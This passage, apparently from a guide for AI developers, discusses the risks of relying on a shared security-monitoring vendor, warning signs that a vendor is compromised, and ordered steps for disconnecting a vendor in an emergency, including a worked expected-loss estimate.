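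A shared vendor can also correct a fault for all its clients at once. After Anthropic found the open connection, Irregular could repair the environment and warn its other clients within days. With four separate vendors, Anthropic's discovery would have led to a repair only at its own vendor, though the other three probably wouldn't have had the same fault. Even a quick repair can't start until someone notices the problem, which took months in Irregular's case. CrowdStrike noticed its mistake quickly, but the mistake had already caused damage.

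Sharing a vendor is easier to justify for staff laptops than for systems that could expose model weights. The vendor can reduce the danger by keeping clients' systems separate and releasing updates to them at different times. But developers rarely say who monitors their systems, so no developer can tell how many rivals depend on the same firm. A regulator or industry body could collect that information in confidence.

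### Signs of trouble

A developer may see signs of a problem before the vendor reports one:

- **Unexpected usage.** The attackers who stole METR's API key in March used up a lot of its credits. A sudden rise in what a vendor's account spends, reads or downloads deserves a call the same day.
- **Unusual access.** The vendor's account logs in from a new place, creates new keys or opens systems that its work doesn't require.
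- **Unplanned updates.** The vendor's software changes outside the agreed schedule, or contacts internet addresses it has never used before.
- **Missed tests.** The vendor stops reporting staged attacks that it used to catch, or its alerts drop although traffic hasn't changed.
- **Trouble at another client.** Any developer that used Irregular had good reason to search its own records as soon as Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.
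- **Evasive answers.** The vendor won't say whether other clients are affected, or its explanation keeps changing.

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. A new analyst may log in from a different city, and a quiet week may mean only that little happened. The developer should ask the vendor a specific question, such as whether anyone else has used a particular key, and set a deadline for the answer. If the vendor doesn't answer in time, the developer can suspend the vendor's power to make changes while it investigates.

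### Removing a vendor in an emergency

Disconnecting a vendor is risky because attackers may get in while nobody is watching. Suppose monitoring lowers the yearly chance of a $300 million breach from 6% to 2%. A week without it then adds about $230,000 to the expected loss. The developer should therefore disconnect a vendor that might be compromised if doing so would lower the chance of a breach through the vendor that week by more than about 0.08 percentage points. This threshold is low, but it would be higher if attackers knew that monitoring was off.

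The right response depends on whether the vendor has made a mistake or has an intruder. After a faulty update, the developer can block further updates and return to the last version that worked, without removing the software. If an intruder may control the vendor's systems, the developer has to treat everything the vendor could read or change as unsafe. It should then take these steps in order:

1. **Cut the vendor's access.** Cancel its keys, lock its accounts and block its connections, starting with those that can change something. The developer must be able to do this without using the vendor's own software.
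2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs and a few affected machines before anyone uninstalls anything, because removing the software may also erase the intruder's tracks.
3. **Put other cover in place.** In-house staff or a second vendor should watch the most valuable systems first. Basic protection built into the operating system is better than nothing on the rest.
4. **Remove the software in stages.** Start with a few unimportant machines. Security software is often deeply embedded in the operating system, and a hurried removal could crash the computers it used to protect.
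5. **Replace exposed passwords and keys.** This includes any that passed through the vendor's logs or sat on machines running its software. On each machine, the replacement should wait until the vendor's software has gone or can no longer send data out. Otherwise the intruder may get the new keys too. The most dangerous keys shouldn't wait. The developer can cancel them at once and issue new ones from a clean machine.
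6. **Search for anything left behind.** The vendor or the intruder may have created extra accounts, scheduled tasks or exceptions to firewall rules. Subcontractors may also have their own access.

These steps are much easier with a current list of the vendor's accounts, keys, software and connections. The developer can practise removing the vendor from a small group of machines once a year, with the vendor's help. It should also keep a contact at the vendor throughout a real removal, since the vendor's staff may be the only people who know what the intruder touched.
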